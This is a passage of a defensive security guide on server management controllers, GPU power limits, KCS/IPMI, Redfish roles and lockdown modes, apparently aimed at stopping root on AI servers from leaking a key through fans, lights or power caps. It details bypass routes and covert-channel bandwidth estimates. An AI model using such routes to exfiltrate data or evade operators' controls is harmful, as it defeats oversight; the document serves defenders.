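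### Refusing changes in the GPU's firmware

A ceiling would be unnecessary if the GPU itself rejected limits from the host. NVIDIA's open-source code for BMCs contains a mechanism that may do this. It defines "reconfiguration permissions" for 24 GPU settings. For each setting, the BMC can separately allow or disallow changes by software on the host and changes through Data Object Exchange, a way of passing structured messages to a device over its PCIe connection.

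Several of the 24 settings affect power:

- the current, rated, maximum and minimum limits on total GPU power
- the clock limit
- a scaling factor for peak power
- two privilege levels for power smoothing

The same code, which NVIDIA wrote to run on the BMC, includes a command-line tool that can read and change these permissions. A permission can be persistent or apply only until a particular kind of reset. For a lasting lock, the operator would want to disallow both kinds, because blocking only persistent changes might still allow temporary ones.

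The mechanism therefore exists, but the code doesn't show that it stops root from changing the limit with nvidia-smi on a running server. The permissions could apply only to stored settings that the GPU loads when it resets, while the driver still accepts ordinary power-limit requests. The BMC code only sends the permission to the GPU, and the GPU's firmware controls enforcement.

An operator can test whether the BMC can stop root on the host from changing a GPU's power limit. The operator uses the BMC to disallow host changes, tries as root on the host to lower the limit by a few watts, and reads the limit back through the BMC. The operator then does the same with a clock lock, and repeats both checks after a GPU reset and a full restart. Until a server passes this test, a defender should assume that root can still change the limit.

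The permission also needs checking after each change. *Adding fixes to correctly update PRCKnob over DOE*, by the developer raghulr, corrected BMC code that set the host's permission wrongly when an administrator changed the permission for Data Object Exchange. An operator with the faulty version could have believed that the host had no access when it did.

Root may also be able to restore its own permission. NVIDIA calls these settings "PRC knobs", and according to the release notes for its *gpu-admin-tools*, which administrators run on the host, the May 2026 version added an option to write them directly. If the GPU accepts such a write from root, root can undo the lock. Kernel lockdown may help, because it blocks direct access to a PCI device's memory, which tools of this kind usually need.

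### BlueField's host privileges

NVIDIA already restricts the host more clearly on another product, BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, operating system and BMC. NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management* describes a setting on that BMC that determines how much the host may change on the card.

| What the host can do | Privileged (default) | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Update firmware or write to the card's flash memory | Yes | No |
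| Change the card's stored global, host and port settings | Yes | No |
| Reset the network card | Yes | No |
| Reach the card's processors through its management interface | Yes | No |
| Read the physical port counters | Yes | No |

An administrator changes this setting over the management network, and the change takes effect after the server is switched off and on again. In restricted mode, the card rejects requests even from root on the host. A defender would want this arrangement for GPU power limits because the restriction is enforced outside the host and its kernel.

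BlueField-3 ships in privileged mode, however, so an operator gets no protection unless they change the setting. Individual permissions override the general mode if they conflict. For example, an administrator who has explicitly enabled firmware updates has to return that permission to its default before they can switch the card to restricted mode. The list of permissions doesn't include port lights, so an operator should test whether the host can still make the lights blink.

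The BlueField card's power cap has a safer default than a GPU's power limit. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the BlueField BMC, nobody can adjust the cap until an administrator enables adjustment from the BMC's command prompt. The cap is then a percentage of the card's maximum power. On a GPU, root on the host can by default change the limit as soon as the driver loads.

### Virtual machines with a whole GPU

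Cloud providers often give a customer's virtual machine direct use of a whole GPU, which is called passthrough. The customer runs the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine, and the driver checks whether a program has administrator rights there, so a customer with root in the virtual machine can normally send the same power and clock requests as root on an ordinary server.

Locks in the host's operating system don't affect these requests, because the host's driver never handles them. Modifying the host's driver wouldn't help either, because the customer supplies their own driver. A BMC cap still works as a ceiling, since the GPU applies it below any driver. An operator that rents out GPUs this way should test its locks as root inside a virtual machine.

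When several virtual machines share one GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, however, the host's driver still controls the physical GPU, so a customer shouldn't be able to set its power limit.

Some NVIDIA GPUs also offer confidential computing, which keeps the data in a virtual machine and its GPU secret even from the host's administrators. In this mode the customer controls the driver, so a lock on power limits has to restrain the customer, whom confidential computing is designed to protect from the host. Confidential computing is therefore no reason to expect the GPU to reject power requests from malware that has root inside the protected virtual machine. It may also make that malware harder for the operator to see.

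An operator that uses this mode should test the power and clock commands from inside the protected machine and check that the BMC's cap still applies. The May 2026 version of gpu-admin-tools rejects attempts to turn on the mode for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine GPUs with Grace processors.

### AMD GPUs

AMD's Linux driver exposes a GPU's power cap as an hwmon file in /sys. The driver defines minimum, default, current and maximum limits, much like NVIDIA's. Root can set the cap by writing to the file or using AMD's command-line tool, amd-smi. Ordinary users can only read it.

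The cap is a file, so a defender can protect it the same way as a fan file. An AppArmor or SELinux policy can deny writes to the cap while still letting a program use the GPU, which is hard to do with NVIDIA's driver. The policy should also cover the files that set clock speeds and performance levels, which are in the GPU's own directory, not with the hwmon files.

As with fans, neither such a policy nor kernel lockdown stops an unconfined root account from changing the cap.

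Some servers with AMD GPUs also let the BMC set a GPU power limit, but NVIDIA's rule may not apply to them. An operator can test whether the lower limit always takes effect by setting different limits from the host and the BMC, reading back the limit in force, then swapping the two values and reading it again.

### What a frozen limit costs

Data centres change power caps for good reasons, so a limit that nobody can change has drawbacks. Suppose a row of racks has 120 kilowatts available, enough for ten DGX B200 servers capped at 12 kilowatts each or twenty capped at 6. An operator that can adjust the caps might install fifteen and lower the caps only when all of them are busy. If it freezes every cap at 12 kilowatts, it can safely install only ten. If it freezes them at 6, the GPUs run more slowly even when there is power to spare.

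Removing the power capping feature altogether is worse than fixing the cap at a safe level, which still protects the server when power supplies fail. NVIDIA's guide requires power capping to use N+N redundancy safely. In this setup, a server has twice as many power supplies as it needs and can lose half of them. Without a cap, the server could draw more power than the remaining supplies can deliver.

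If part of the electricity supply or cooling fails, an operator that cannot change its GPUs' power caps also has to stop some jobs or switch off servers, instead of slowing every GPU and letting the jobs continue.

A reasonable compromise is to take control of the GPU power limit away from the host and leave it with the BMC, provided that tests show the GPU rejects the host's changes. Operators could still manage a power budget from outside the host, including with software like the Domain Power Service in NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, which divides a server's budget between its GPUs and processors. An attacker would need access to the BMC or that software to change the limit.

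The operator could also restrict how often the caps change and how many values they can take. If one server's cap can take four values and change once an hour, each change carries at most two bits, because four values can represent any pair of bits. Sending a 256-bit key would then take at least 128 hours, or more than five days. But if an attacker can choose the caps of a thousand servers separately, a single round of changes could carry 2,000 bits, enough for the whole key. Using the same cap on every server would limit the entire cluster to two bits an hour.

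## The host's local connection to the management controller

On most servers, an attacker with root access to the host can raise the BMC's cap on GPU power, so the cap offers little protection against them. The BMC accepts commands over its local link to the host without a password and usually gives them administrator rights. Root can also control the fans in most AI servers over the same link.

### Why KCS needs no password

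The usual form of this link is KCS. The server's start-up firmware often uses it during boot, and administrators use it to set up a new BMC that has no network address or password yet. Both uses assume that whoever controls the host is also allowed to control the BMC.

Cisco relied on the same assumption in its response to a 2013 US government warning about IPMI. It said the most secure way to set the encryption keys for remote IPMI was from the host's operating system, because the keys then never cross the network. One of its examples uses the local connection to turn off an option that lets remote users connect without authentication. Malware with root access could presumably turn the option back on the same way.

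Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that any user of the host's operating system who can reach the KCS device can change the BMC's settings without authentication. Such a user can create BMC accounts, change passwords and open the BMC's command line as an administrator. Usually only root can reach the device, but most operating systems can be configured to allow wider access.

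Anyone with root on the host can therefore usually create a BMC administrator account on the same server. An attacker who can also reach the management network can use the account from there too. The account remains after the host's operating system is reinstalled, because the BMC keeps its accounts in its own storage. An operator who cleans up after an attack has to check the BMC accounts as well.

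Root access on one server doesn't provide KCS access to other servers' BMCs. Software in an ordinary virtual machine can't use KCS to reach the physical server's BMC, and ordinary containers don't get the IPMI device. Operators sometimes give a monitoring container access to the device to read temperatures. Linux's IPMI driver doesn't separate commands that read values from commands that set them, so an attacker who takes over that container may be able to control the fans too.

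Some servers, including many with Arm processors, use a link called SSIF instead of KCS. It carries the same commands and also requires no login, so operators of these servers should check that any lock described as a KCS setting covers SSIF.

### Fans, lights and power through the BMC

ASRock Rack publishes the commands for controlling fans on its server motherboards in *How to modify the mainboard/system fan control*. These commands can run the fans at full speed, at half speed or automatically, and can change the table that ties fan speed to temperature. A program on the host can send them without the user name and password that an administrator needs to send them over the network.

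Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* describes an IPMI command that caps all four GPUs in a server at 500, 600 or 700 watts each. Root could use it to change the server's total GPU limit by up to 800 watts. Lenovo tells technicians to wait 30 to 50 seconds before they read the new value back. If each change takes that long, a choice between three values carries about 1.6 bits per change. Sending a 256-bit key would then take roughly 80 to 135 minutes, and the GPUs would have to be busy the whole time.

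Root can apparently change the DGX B200's server-wide power budget over this link too, with the IPMI command that NVIDIA documents.

Manufacturers have also added their own IPMI commands to the standard one for a server's identify light. Debian's manual for *ipmi-oem*, a tool that sends such commands, includes one that turns a Fujitsu server's identify light on or off and one that sets a power limit in watts on two older Dell models.

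### Removing the host's IPMI driver

Operators can't turn off KCS on Oracle's servers, and Oracle tells them to control access to it through the host's operating system. File permissions and security policies have the same weaknesses here as for fan files. Leaving the IPMI driver out of the kernel is stronger, but as with a missing fan driver, it stops root only with kernel lockdown and modules signed by the operator.

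An attacker who controls the kernel can get past all of these measures, since KCS itself still accepts commands.

Oracle also offers a network link inside the server that, unlike KCS, requires a login, and recommends it as an alternative for configuring the BMC. The link is safer for administrators to use, but it doesn't restrict root while KCS stays open.

### Closing KCS from the BMC

A setting on the BMC is better because the host's kernel has no say in whether the BMC accepts a command. Intel's *What is the Meaning of the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Policy Message* describes three modes on server boards that Intel has since discontinued:

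- Allow All accepts every IPMI command from the host and is the mode for setting up a new server.
- Restricted accepts only the commands on a list in the BMC's firmware.
- Deny All refuses IPMI commands over KCS.

None of the modes affects administrators who log in over the network. According to Intel's *How to set the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Policy Control*, changing Deny All back to Allow All requires an authenticated session from outside the host. A root user on the host therefore can't reverse Deny All with root privileges alone.

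The lock fails if root already has a BMC account. The operator should close KCS before the server runs any untrusted work, then check the BMC for accounts the operator didn't create.

Lenovo offers a similar choice on its BMC, the XClarity Controller. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* highly recommends disabling KCS unless software on the server needs it. A change to this setting takes effect only after the BMC restarts.

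Besides enabled and disabled, Lenovo has an on-demand setting, which normally keeps KCS closed but opens it for a few minutes during firmware updates so that some Lenovo tools can use it. Root may be able to send other commands during those minutes. Before choosing this setting, an operator should test whether root can start an update and so open KCS at will. The disabled setting avoids this problem.

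### Filtering individual commands

OpenBMC, an open-source project whose firmware many server makers adapt, has a restriction setting with the same three choices as Intel's boards. Its restricted mode uses an allowlist of IPMI commands. The allowlist Intel contributed gives each command a code for the channels that may send it, so an operator can see which commands the host may still send.

| Command from the host | In restricted mode |
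|---|---|
| Read temperatures and other sensors | Allowed |
| Set fan limits, fan speed offsets or cooling parameters | Refused |
| Set the server's power budget or power policies | Refused |
| Set the fault lights of disk drives | Refused |
| Turn on the identify light | Allowed |
| Change a sensor's thresholds or its reported value | Refused |
| Change BMC user names, passwords or access rights | Refused |
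| Send I2C commands to cards in expansion slots | Allowed |
| Change the restriction mode itself | Allowed |

This is close to what a defender wants, because monitoring software can keep reading the sensors while root loses direct control of fans and power. Blocking changes to sensor readings also helps, since a false temperature could make the BMC speed up the fans.

The identify light is the clearest gap, because an attacker who changed it once a second in view of a camera could send a 256-bit key within minutes. Operators that build their own BMC firmware can remove the identify command from the list, and others can cover the light. The I2C command also needs checking, because some cards may accept power or fan settings over I2C.

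The last row of the table may be less serious than it looks. In *ipmi-whitelist:Allow set securitymode cmd from KCS*, Mutyala added the command to the list so that a host in restricted mode could close the link completely, and tested that change. An operator should test whether root can also switch the BMC from restricted mode back to accepting everything, because if it can, the filter is useless against root.

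OpenBMC also doesn't apply the filter until the start-up firmware has finished. Before then, it accepts every command from the host, even in the mode that otherwise refuses everything. An attacker who can change that firmware, or make the server run other software before the operating system, could use this period to send any command. Secure Boot makes that harder. Errors mostly leave the filter on. If the BMC can't read the restriction mode, it falls back to the restricted one, and if it can't read the start-up state, it assumes start-up has finished.

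IPMI 2.0 includes a command filter called the firmware firewall, which Intel's *IPMI Addenda, Errata, and Clarifications* amends. According to *ipmiutil_firewall*, Debian's manual for a tool that configures the filter, it can restrict a single command or even one function of a command. An operator could use it to block a command that sets fan speeds while still allowing the one that reads them.

The firewall is optional in the specification, however, so a server that supports IPMI 2.0 may not have it. BMCs can lack even the mandatory parts. Graphcore's *Summary of supported IPMI commands*, which covers an AI machine's BMC, marks several mandatory commands as unsupported. Some BMC software has its own filter instead. For example, the open-source project openUBMC has a command with an allowlist mode, documented in *Set Firmware Firewall* (2025).

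The ipmiutil tool can list the restrictions in force, which shows whether a BMC supports the standard firewall. To check whether the firewall would stop an attacker with root access, the operator has to try removing a restriction as root over KCS. If the BMC accepts the request, the firewall only protects against accidental changes.

### Dell's removal of manual fan control

Dell went further and removed one fan command from the firmware of its BMC, iDRAC. Owners of Dell servers used to set fan speeds by sending this IPMI command to iDRAC from the host, often to make a noisy machine quieter.

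Cojot (2020) reported on a mailing list for Dell PowerEdge server users that the command stopped working with iDRAC9 version 3.34.34.34. The BMC returned an error for insufficient privilege level. A Dell support engineer confirmed that Dell had revoked the command on purpose, because it let users bypass the cooling algorithm and Dell had never meant to make it public.

The change removed a control that some owners relied on. Cojot had kept the fan of a lightly loaded server at 1,080 revolutions per minute, while iDRAC's automatic control ran it at 3,700 to 4,300 because the server contained parts that Dell hadn't supplied. Some owners went back to version 3.30.30.30, the last to accept the command. An attacker who can install old firmware could also go back to that version. Since version 7.00.00.172, iDRAC9 has blocked downgrades to anything earlier, so operators should update to at least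 that version.

Administrators can still control the fans in coarser ways. They can turn off the extra cooling for a slot that holds a third-party card, as Dell's engineer suggested to Cojot. They can also add an offset, from low to maximum, that raises the fans above the speed the cooling algorithm has chosen, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on fan settings.

An attacker who can change the fan offset still has up to five noise levels to choose from, because the offset can be set to off, low, medium, high or maximum. Dell's configuration tool, racadm, also has a version that runs on the host, so the operator should test whether root can use it to change the offset. iDRAC9's lockdown mode can block changes to such settings.

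### The Redfish host interface

Closing KCS may leave a second local path open. Some servers have a Redfish host interface, a network connection inside the machine between the host and the BMC. The BMC may appear to the host as a USB network adapter. Programs on the host can use this connection to send the BMC the same kinds of Redfish requests that administrators send over the management network, including requests that change power limits.

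The *Redfish Host Interface Specification* (2023), from the industry group DMTF, requires any account that works over the management network to work through this interface too, with the same permissions. So if root creates a BMC account over KCS, it can use that account through the host interface without access to the management network. Manufacturers may also include a mode that needs no login, which operators should leave off.

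Even with logins required, the BMC may simply give the host an account:

1. A program on the host asks for an account with an IPMI command over the local link.
2. The BMC creates a temporary account, called a bootstrap account, and returns its user name and a random password.
3. The program logs in to Redfish with them over the host interface.

DMTF states that anyone with root on the host can get a temporary bootstrap account on the management controller (BMC). The account works only on the host interface, and the BMC must delete it when the host or the BMC restarts. However, DMTF recommends that the host use it to create a permanent account and then delete the temporary one. If the bootstrap account's role allows it, an attacker with root can also create a permanent account and keep access after a restart.

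Two settings control whether the BMC issues these accounts. The first turns the feature on or off, and the BMC switches it off after the host receives an account unless the host requested otherwise. The second turns the feature back on after every restart. While the second setting is enabled, root can get a new account by restarting the server, so a defender should disable both.

The start-up firmware can also use the feature itself instead of leaving it to the operating system. Firmware code from NVIDIA fetches a bootstrap account over IPMI. It also has a function that ends the Redfish service for the host when the machine is about to leave the "safe environment" (the code's term).

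An operator that wants to keep the host interface for monitoring can restrict the bootstrap account's role instead. DMTF requires any BMC that issues bootstrap accounts to have a setting for their role. With a read-only role, software on the host could read temperatures and power draw but not change a limit.

Lenovo has a separate setting that restricts the bootstrap account. When it is on, the account can't manage BMC users, roles or login settings, reset the BMC or start-up firmware to factory defaults, or back up and restore the configuration. Lenovo's list of blocked actions doesn't mention fans or power limits. Before relying on this setting, an operator should log in with a restricted bootstrap account and try to change a power limit.

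Closing KCS should also stop the host from getting new bootstrap accounts, because the host requests them with an IPMI command. In the restricted mode described above, the BMC should also reject that command because it isn't on Intel's allowlist. Existing bootstrap accounts stay valid until the next restart, and anyone with another BMC account can keep using the host interface. The operator has to disable that interface separately.

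The wiring is also worth checking, because DMTF permits a design that connects a network card in the host to the management network. The specification does not define any routing beyond the server's own BMC, so root on such a server might be able to reach the BMCs of neighbouring servers.

### Flaws that let the host bypass the locks

These locks only refuse commands, so they fail if software on the host can reach the BMC's hardware directly. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) disclosed such a flaw, nicknamed "pantsdown". Two widely used BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. An attacker with that access can take control of the BMC, whatever its KCS setting.

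MITRE (2019) lists several separate bridges in its official record of the flaw and adds that in unusual cases the access also works from the network. Supermicro named products in its X10 and X11 generations as affected and worked with ASPEED on fixes. BMC firmware can fix the flaw by turning off or restricting the bridges when the BMC starts, so an operator with servers from that period should check that their firmware does this. Kernel lockdown may block some of the routes from the host, but it does not stop an attacker who controls the kernel.

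PMFault, a 2023 paper by Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham, showed that root on the host could, without knowing a BMC password, use a Supermicro X11 server board's management connections to reach the chip that regulates the processor's voltage. Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage to cause calculation errors that broke the protection of Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs from the rest of the machine. They also permanently damaged Xeon processors by raising the voltage.

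Chen and Oswald examined other boards from Supermicro and ASRock. They reported the problem to Supermicro and wrote that, to their knowledge, its 12th-generation boards were not vulnerable. Operators of older boards should ask the manufacturer which BMC firmware contains a fix. Changing the voltage this way affects how much power a processor draws, and neither a power cap nor the lock bit in Intel's power-limit register prevents the change.

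### What closing the link costs

Intel warns that both Restricted and Deny All depart from the IPMI standard and can interfere with management software on the host. Lenovo's XClarity Essentials tools, for example, use KCS, so an administrator who has disabled it must re-enable it before running them and disable it afterwards. On a large cluster, that would reopen the link on every server at each round of maintenance. Updating firmware over the management network avoids this where the manufacturer supports it.

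A restriction may even prevent a server from starting. *Add HIOMAP IPMI cmd to whitelist* (Geissler, 2019) adds a command to OpenBMC's allowlist because machines based on IBM's Power architecture need it to boot. Operators should test a new restriction on one server, through several restarts, before applying it to the rest.

A complete block affects local monitoring most. Software on the host can no longer read fan speeds, power supply faults or the hardware error log from the BMC, and has to get them from a central system that reads the BMCs over the management network. The host also loses the watchdog, a timer that restarts the server if the operating system stops responding. Intel's allowlist for restricted mode keeps the watchdog and most readings available.

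Closing the KCS link also prevents administrators from resetting a forgotten BMC password from the host, which is a common way to regain access. If no BMC account works, someone may then have to go to the server and reset the BMC by hand. An operator should therefore keep a spare administrator password offline and test it before closing the link.

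## Management-controller accounts, roles and lockdown modes

Once an operator has closed KCS and the other local links, a program has to log in before it can set a fan speed or a power limit through the BMC. An attacker who steals a BMC account's password gets that account's rights. Many of these accounts belong to software, such as monitoring services and cluster-management tools, and operators often give the accounts more rights than they need.

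### Redfish's standard roles

Redfish divides rights into privileges and groups the privileges into roles. DMTF's *Redfish Specification* (2025) requires every BMC that follows the standard to offer three roles:

| Privilege | What it mainly allows | Administrator | Operator | ReadOnly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Log in and read most information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConfigureSelf | Change one's own password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
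| ConfigureComponents | Change the server's hardware settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| ConfigureManager | Change the BMC's own settings | Yes | No | No |
| ConfigureUsers | Create, change and delete accounts | Yes | No | No |

Each account has exactly one role, and nobody can change the privileges of these three. (Redfish's Operator role is unrelated to the cluster operator.)

DMTF also publishes a privilege registry, a list of the privileges that each type of request needs. Google generates part of its BMC software from this registry, and its code contains the following requirements:

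| Action | Privilege needed | Can an Operator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a power limit | ConfigureManager | No |
| Change a fan setting | ConfigureManager | No |
| Turn on the location light of a server or drive | ConfigureComponents | Yes |
| Turn a server on or off, or restart it | ConfigureComponents | Yes |
| Change start-up firmware settings or Secure Boot | ConfigureComponents | Yes |
| Install firmware | ConfigureComponents | Yes |
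| Clear a log | ConfigureManager | No |

The standard Operator role therefore cannot directly control fans or power limits, but it can switch the location light on or off and cut a server's power draw by turning the server off.

An Operator account can weaken the locks on the host, which makes it more dangerous than the first three rows suggest. Secure Boot helps stop an attacker from adding a missing fan driver, but an Operator can turn Secure Boot off and restart the server. If the start-up firmware has a setting for Intel's power-limit lock, an Operator may be able to change that too. An attacker with an Operator account and root on the host could then use controls that the defender thought were closed.

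The registry also leaves some indirect ways to change power and noise. Redfish treats GPUs as processors, and changing a processor's settings requires only ConfigureComponents. Those settings can include a clock limit, so an Operator might be able to lower a GPU's power draw on some BMCs. Controlling the pumps in liquid-cooling equipment or the outlets on a rack's power strip also requires only ConfigureComponents, although controlling a server's fans requires ConfigureManager. The liquid-cooling equipment and power strips usually have their own controllers and accounts, which the defender should check separately.

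ReadOnly is the safest choice for monitoring software.

### Custom roles and overrides

Software that adjusts power limits can't use the ReadOnly role. Under the standard privileges, it needs ConfigureManager, which also covers the BMC's network services, logs and virtual media (a feature that presents a remote disk image to the server as if it were plugged in). A service that only needs to lower power caps during an electricity shortage would also get these other rights.

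A custom role can help a little. DMTF allows BMCs to support roles that administrators build from a chosen set of privileges, but doesn't require it. An operator could create a role with ConfigureManager but without ConfigureUsers, so that an attacker who took over the power service couldn't create new accounts. The role would still allow control of the fans and the BMC's other settings.

DMTF also defines narrower standard roles that manufacturers may include. One of them, SystemOperator, is for people who only restart servers and configure their interfaces. It depends on the OperateSystems privilege, which Google's code doesn't accept for any request, so the role would be of little use on a BMC with the same code.

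Separating power limits from everything else takes a privilege of the manufacturer's own and an override, which is an exception to the registry's normal rule. There are three types:

- A property override changes the privilege needed for one setting, wherever it appears in a type of resource.
- A resource override applies to a particular item, such as one named server.
- A subordinate override applies to a resource only when it belongs to another type of resource. For example, changing a network interface needs ConfigureManager if the interface belongs to the BMC, but only ConfigureComponents if it belongs to the server.

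An override can also require two privileges at once. To take the location light away from Operators, a manufacturer could add a property override like this:

```
Normal rule:  any chassis setting          -> ConfigureComponents
Override:     chassis location light only  -> ConfigureManager
```

The manufacturer would need the same override for the server and drive lights, which belong to other resources.

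Even with an override, an Administrator could normally give the new privilege to any account. To prevent this, DMTF lets a manufacturer reserve a privilege for a restricted role. The BMC must then stop administrators from creating accounts with that role, changing the password of an account that has it, or adding the privilege to a custom role. A manufacturer could use this to stop ordinary administrators from changing power limits. The operator can't add the restriction on its own unless it builds its own BMC firmware.

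### How closely BMCs follow the standard

BMCs often support less than the specification allows. When OpenBMC's developers first generated code from the registry, they left out overrides and manufacturers' own resources, according to *Automate PrivilegeRegistry to code*. Google's code has no overrides either. On firmware like this, every setting in a resource needs the same privilege unless the developers wrote an exception by hand.

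The same role can also have different rights in different firmware versions. Patel (2021) proposed four changes in *bmcweb* to make OpenBMC match the registry. Two gave Operators more access, including the right to reset the start-up firmware's settings. The other two took away rights to request certificates and change some network settings. Anyone who had tested the Operator role before such an update would need to test it again.

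Some manufacturers have permission systems that are older than Redfish. According to HPE's *Managing iLO Users*, each account on iLO, the BMC in HPE servers, has a set of individual privileges, and iLO reports whichever of the three Redfish roles describes them. A defender should check the individual privileges, because the role only summarizes them. Lenovo's *PATCH* shows that custom roles on the XClarity Controller also use the manufacturer's own privileges, such as those for restarting the server, basic configuration and clearing event logs.

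Licences can also affect access. Lenovo's *GET* describes a GPU power limit that software can set in one-watt steps on the XClarity Controller 2. Without a Platinum licence, the controller hides the current limit and the control mode. This would count as a lock only if a test showed that the controller also rejects changes to the limit.

The DGX B300 shows why AI operators in particular need to test. NVIDIA says the server's BMC follows version 1.7.0 of the Redfish specification and a set of resource definitions from 2019. DMTF didn't add the error messages for restricted roles to its registries until December 2020, so the B300 probably lacks that feature. NVIDIA also put the server-wide power cap in a custom resource that DMTF's registry doesn't cover, so the standard doesn't determine whether an account with the Operator role can change the cap.

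An operator can find out which roles can control the fans, LEDs and power limit by creating a test account for each role and using it to write the current settings back to the BMC. If the BMC accepts a request, that role can control that setting, even though nothing visible changes.

### IPMI's privilege levels

IPMI has a simpler system, with a few levels that each include the rights of the ones below.

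| IPMI level | What it normally allows |
|---|---|
| Callback | Ask the BMC to call back over a modem or serial line, which is now obsolete |
| User | Read sensors and status |
| Operator | Turn the server on and off, switch the identify light and use most other commands |
| Administrator | Everything, including changes to accounts and network access |

IPMI also has a privilege level for manufacturers' own use. It has no custom roles, so an account allowed to restart a server can usually blink its light too.

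IPMI's Operator level also differs from the Redfish role of the same name. An IPMI Operator can normally set a server's power limit with the standard command, which comes from an extension called DCMI (Data Center Manageability Interface), but a Redfish Operator can't set the limit. Manufacturers define most IPMI commands for fan speeds and decide which level they need.

The same account often works with both IPMI and Redfish. On the DGX B300, for example, NVIDIA lets IPMI users with the required privileges log in to Redfish. A defender might test an Operator account through Redfish, see the BMC reject a new power limit, and miss that the same account can set it with an IPMI command. DMTF warns that Redfish privileges don't necessarily carry over to a BMC's other services. An Administrator who logs in over SSH, a protocol for remote command lines, might become root on the BMC.

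Turning off IPMI over the network removes this problem, along with an old weakness in how IPMI 2.0 checks passwords. During login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the user has proved that they know it. Anyone on the management network who can name a valid account can collect that value and try to guess the password on another computer, where the BMC can't limit the number of attempts. Operators who must keep IPMI should use long random passwords. Some BMCs also let an administrator restrict an account to Redfish alone.

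### Dell's lockdown mode

Roles restrict particular accounts, while a BMC lockdown mode restricts everyone until an administrator turns it off. Dell's iDRAC9 has the best-documented lockdown mode, which requires an Enterprise or Datacenter licence. While it is on, even full administrators can read but not change most settings.

However, Dell's *iDRAC* support article on the mode lists several tasks that still work during lockdown:

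- setting the power cap and power priority
- turning the server on or off, or resetting it
- identifying the chassis or the storage controller
- running diagnostics
- replacing parts

Lockdown leaves two of the three outputs, power and lights, open to control. Fan settings aren't on Dell's list of what still works in lockdown. Dell calls the list a selection, so their absence doesn't prove that lockdown blocks them. But a fan offset is a configuration setting, and lockdown is supposed to block configuration changes. An operator can check by trying to change the offset with lockdown on.

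The exceptions fit the mode's purpose. Dell's *iDRAC9 System Lockdown* (2023) describes the mode as a way to prevent drift, the gradual build-up of unplanned differences in firmware and settings between servers. Administrators unlock the servers at the start of a maintenance period and lock them again at the end. Between those periods, staff still need to restart a crashed server, find it in a rack or lower its power cap when electricity is short, and none of these actions causes drift.

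For a covert channel, the exceptions are a serious gap. The power cap may not be much slower than the identify light, which could carry a 256-bit key within minutes. Dell doesn't give a response time for the cap, but NVIDIA's documentation for the DGX B300 shows a correction time of one to two seconds for one of its power caps. If an attacker could switch a busy server between two caps every two seconds, each change would carry one bit:

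```
256 bits x 2 seconds per bit = 512 seconds, or about 8.5 minutes
```

Restarts are far slower. At five minutes each, 256 of them would take more than 21 hours, and staff would probably notice.

Lockdown is still useful against an attacker with a BMC account because it blocks firmware downgrades and stops anyone from adding or removing users. It also protects the firmware of some network cards against malware on the host. Dell owners should use lockdown to protect the fans and the BMC's configuration, and make accounts read-only wherever possible to protect the power cap and the light.

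iDRAC10, the BMC in Dell's newer servers, still has a System Configuration Lockdown mode. Its exceptions may differ from those in iDRAC9, so operators should repeat the tests on iDRAC10.

### Other manufacturers' modes

Other manufacturers' security modes have similar names but often do something different. In this table, "open" means that an account with the necessary rights can still change the output while the mode is on.

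| Mode | Power limit | Fan settings | Location light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell iDRAC9 lockdown | Open | Probably blocked | Open |
| Dell iDRAC10 lockdown | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test |
| Supermicro system lockdown | Needs a test | Probably blocked | Needs a test |
| HPE iLO security states | Open | Open | Open |
| Lenovo XClarity security modes | Open | Open | Open |

Supermicro's system lockdown is the most similar to Dell's. It blocks firmware updates and configuration changes, and the fan mode is part of the BMC's configuration. Restarts, power caps and identify lights are everyday operations on Supermicro servers too, so a defender should assume that lockdown doesn't block them until a test shows otherwise.

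HPE's security states mainly determine which encryption and login methods iLO accepts. An administrator who logs in by an approved method can still change power and fan settings. But from the High Security state upwards, iLO requires a user name and password for management commands from the host, which it may not require in the default state. The states that meet US government cryptography standards also turn off IPMI over the network.

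Lenovo's security modes for the XClarity Controller likewise deal mostly with encryption and older protocols. Some of Lenovo's edge servers, which run outside data centres, have a System Lockdown Mode that keeps the server from starting after suspected tampering, so it doesn't restrict control of fans, lights or power limits on a server that is running normally.

### Who can lift a lock

An attacker with full administrator rights on an iDRAC9 can turn lockdown mode off, change a setting and turn the mode back on without a restart. Administrators can switch the mode from the web interface or with Dell's racadm tool, and it also appears in the setup menu opened by pressing F2 at start-up.

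The virtual console, which gives a remote user the server's screen and keyboard, keeps working during lockdown. A user who can open it and restart the server may therefore be able to reach the setup menu remotely. The operator should protect the menu with a password and test whether lockdown can be lifted from there or by running racadm as root on the host. iDRAC has a setting that stops racadm on the host from changing the BMC's configuration.

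HPE's strictest security states are harder to leave, because an administrator has to reset iLO to its factory settings first. The reset would erase iLO's accounts and network settings, so the operator would probably notice. However, the security states don't restrict control of the fans or power limits, so the reset requirement wouldn't protect them.

A good lockdown would require two people to lift it. Few BMCs offer this, but an operator can come close by keeping the administrator password offline and giving staff and software lower-privilege roles for daily work.

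### Logging changes

Logs help where a lock still lets software control an output. iDRAC9 records configuration changes in its lifecycle log and can send alerts about them, so an operator can investigate any change made outside a maintenance period. The operator should check that actions the lock permits, such as setting a new power cap or sending an identify request, also trigger alerts.

In April 2024 DMTF added a standard message to Redfish that a BMC can send when a user changes the value of a setting. A power cap that changed every two seconds would produce 30 such messages a minute, which monitoring software could easily detect. BMCs that follow older versions of the standard, like the DGX B300's, may not support the message, in which case the operator would have to poll the settings.

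The BMC should send its log entries to another machine immediately, because an administrator can clear the log. Lenovo makes clearing event logs a separate privilege, so a custom role can include configuration rights without the right to clear logs. An administrator can also stop the BMC from sending messages. With Redfish, a BMC can send a heartbeat message at regular intervals, and if the heartbeats stop, the operator knows that something is wrong with the BMC or its reporting.

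An alert may still come too late to protect a key. If transferring a key takes eight and a half minutes, a security team that reads its alerts once an hour will find out after the key has been transferred. Automatic action, such as disabling the account after several changes in a row, would be more effective.

### Flaws in the BMC's firmware

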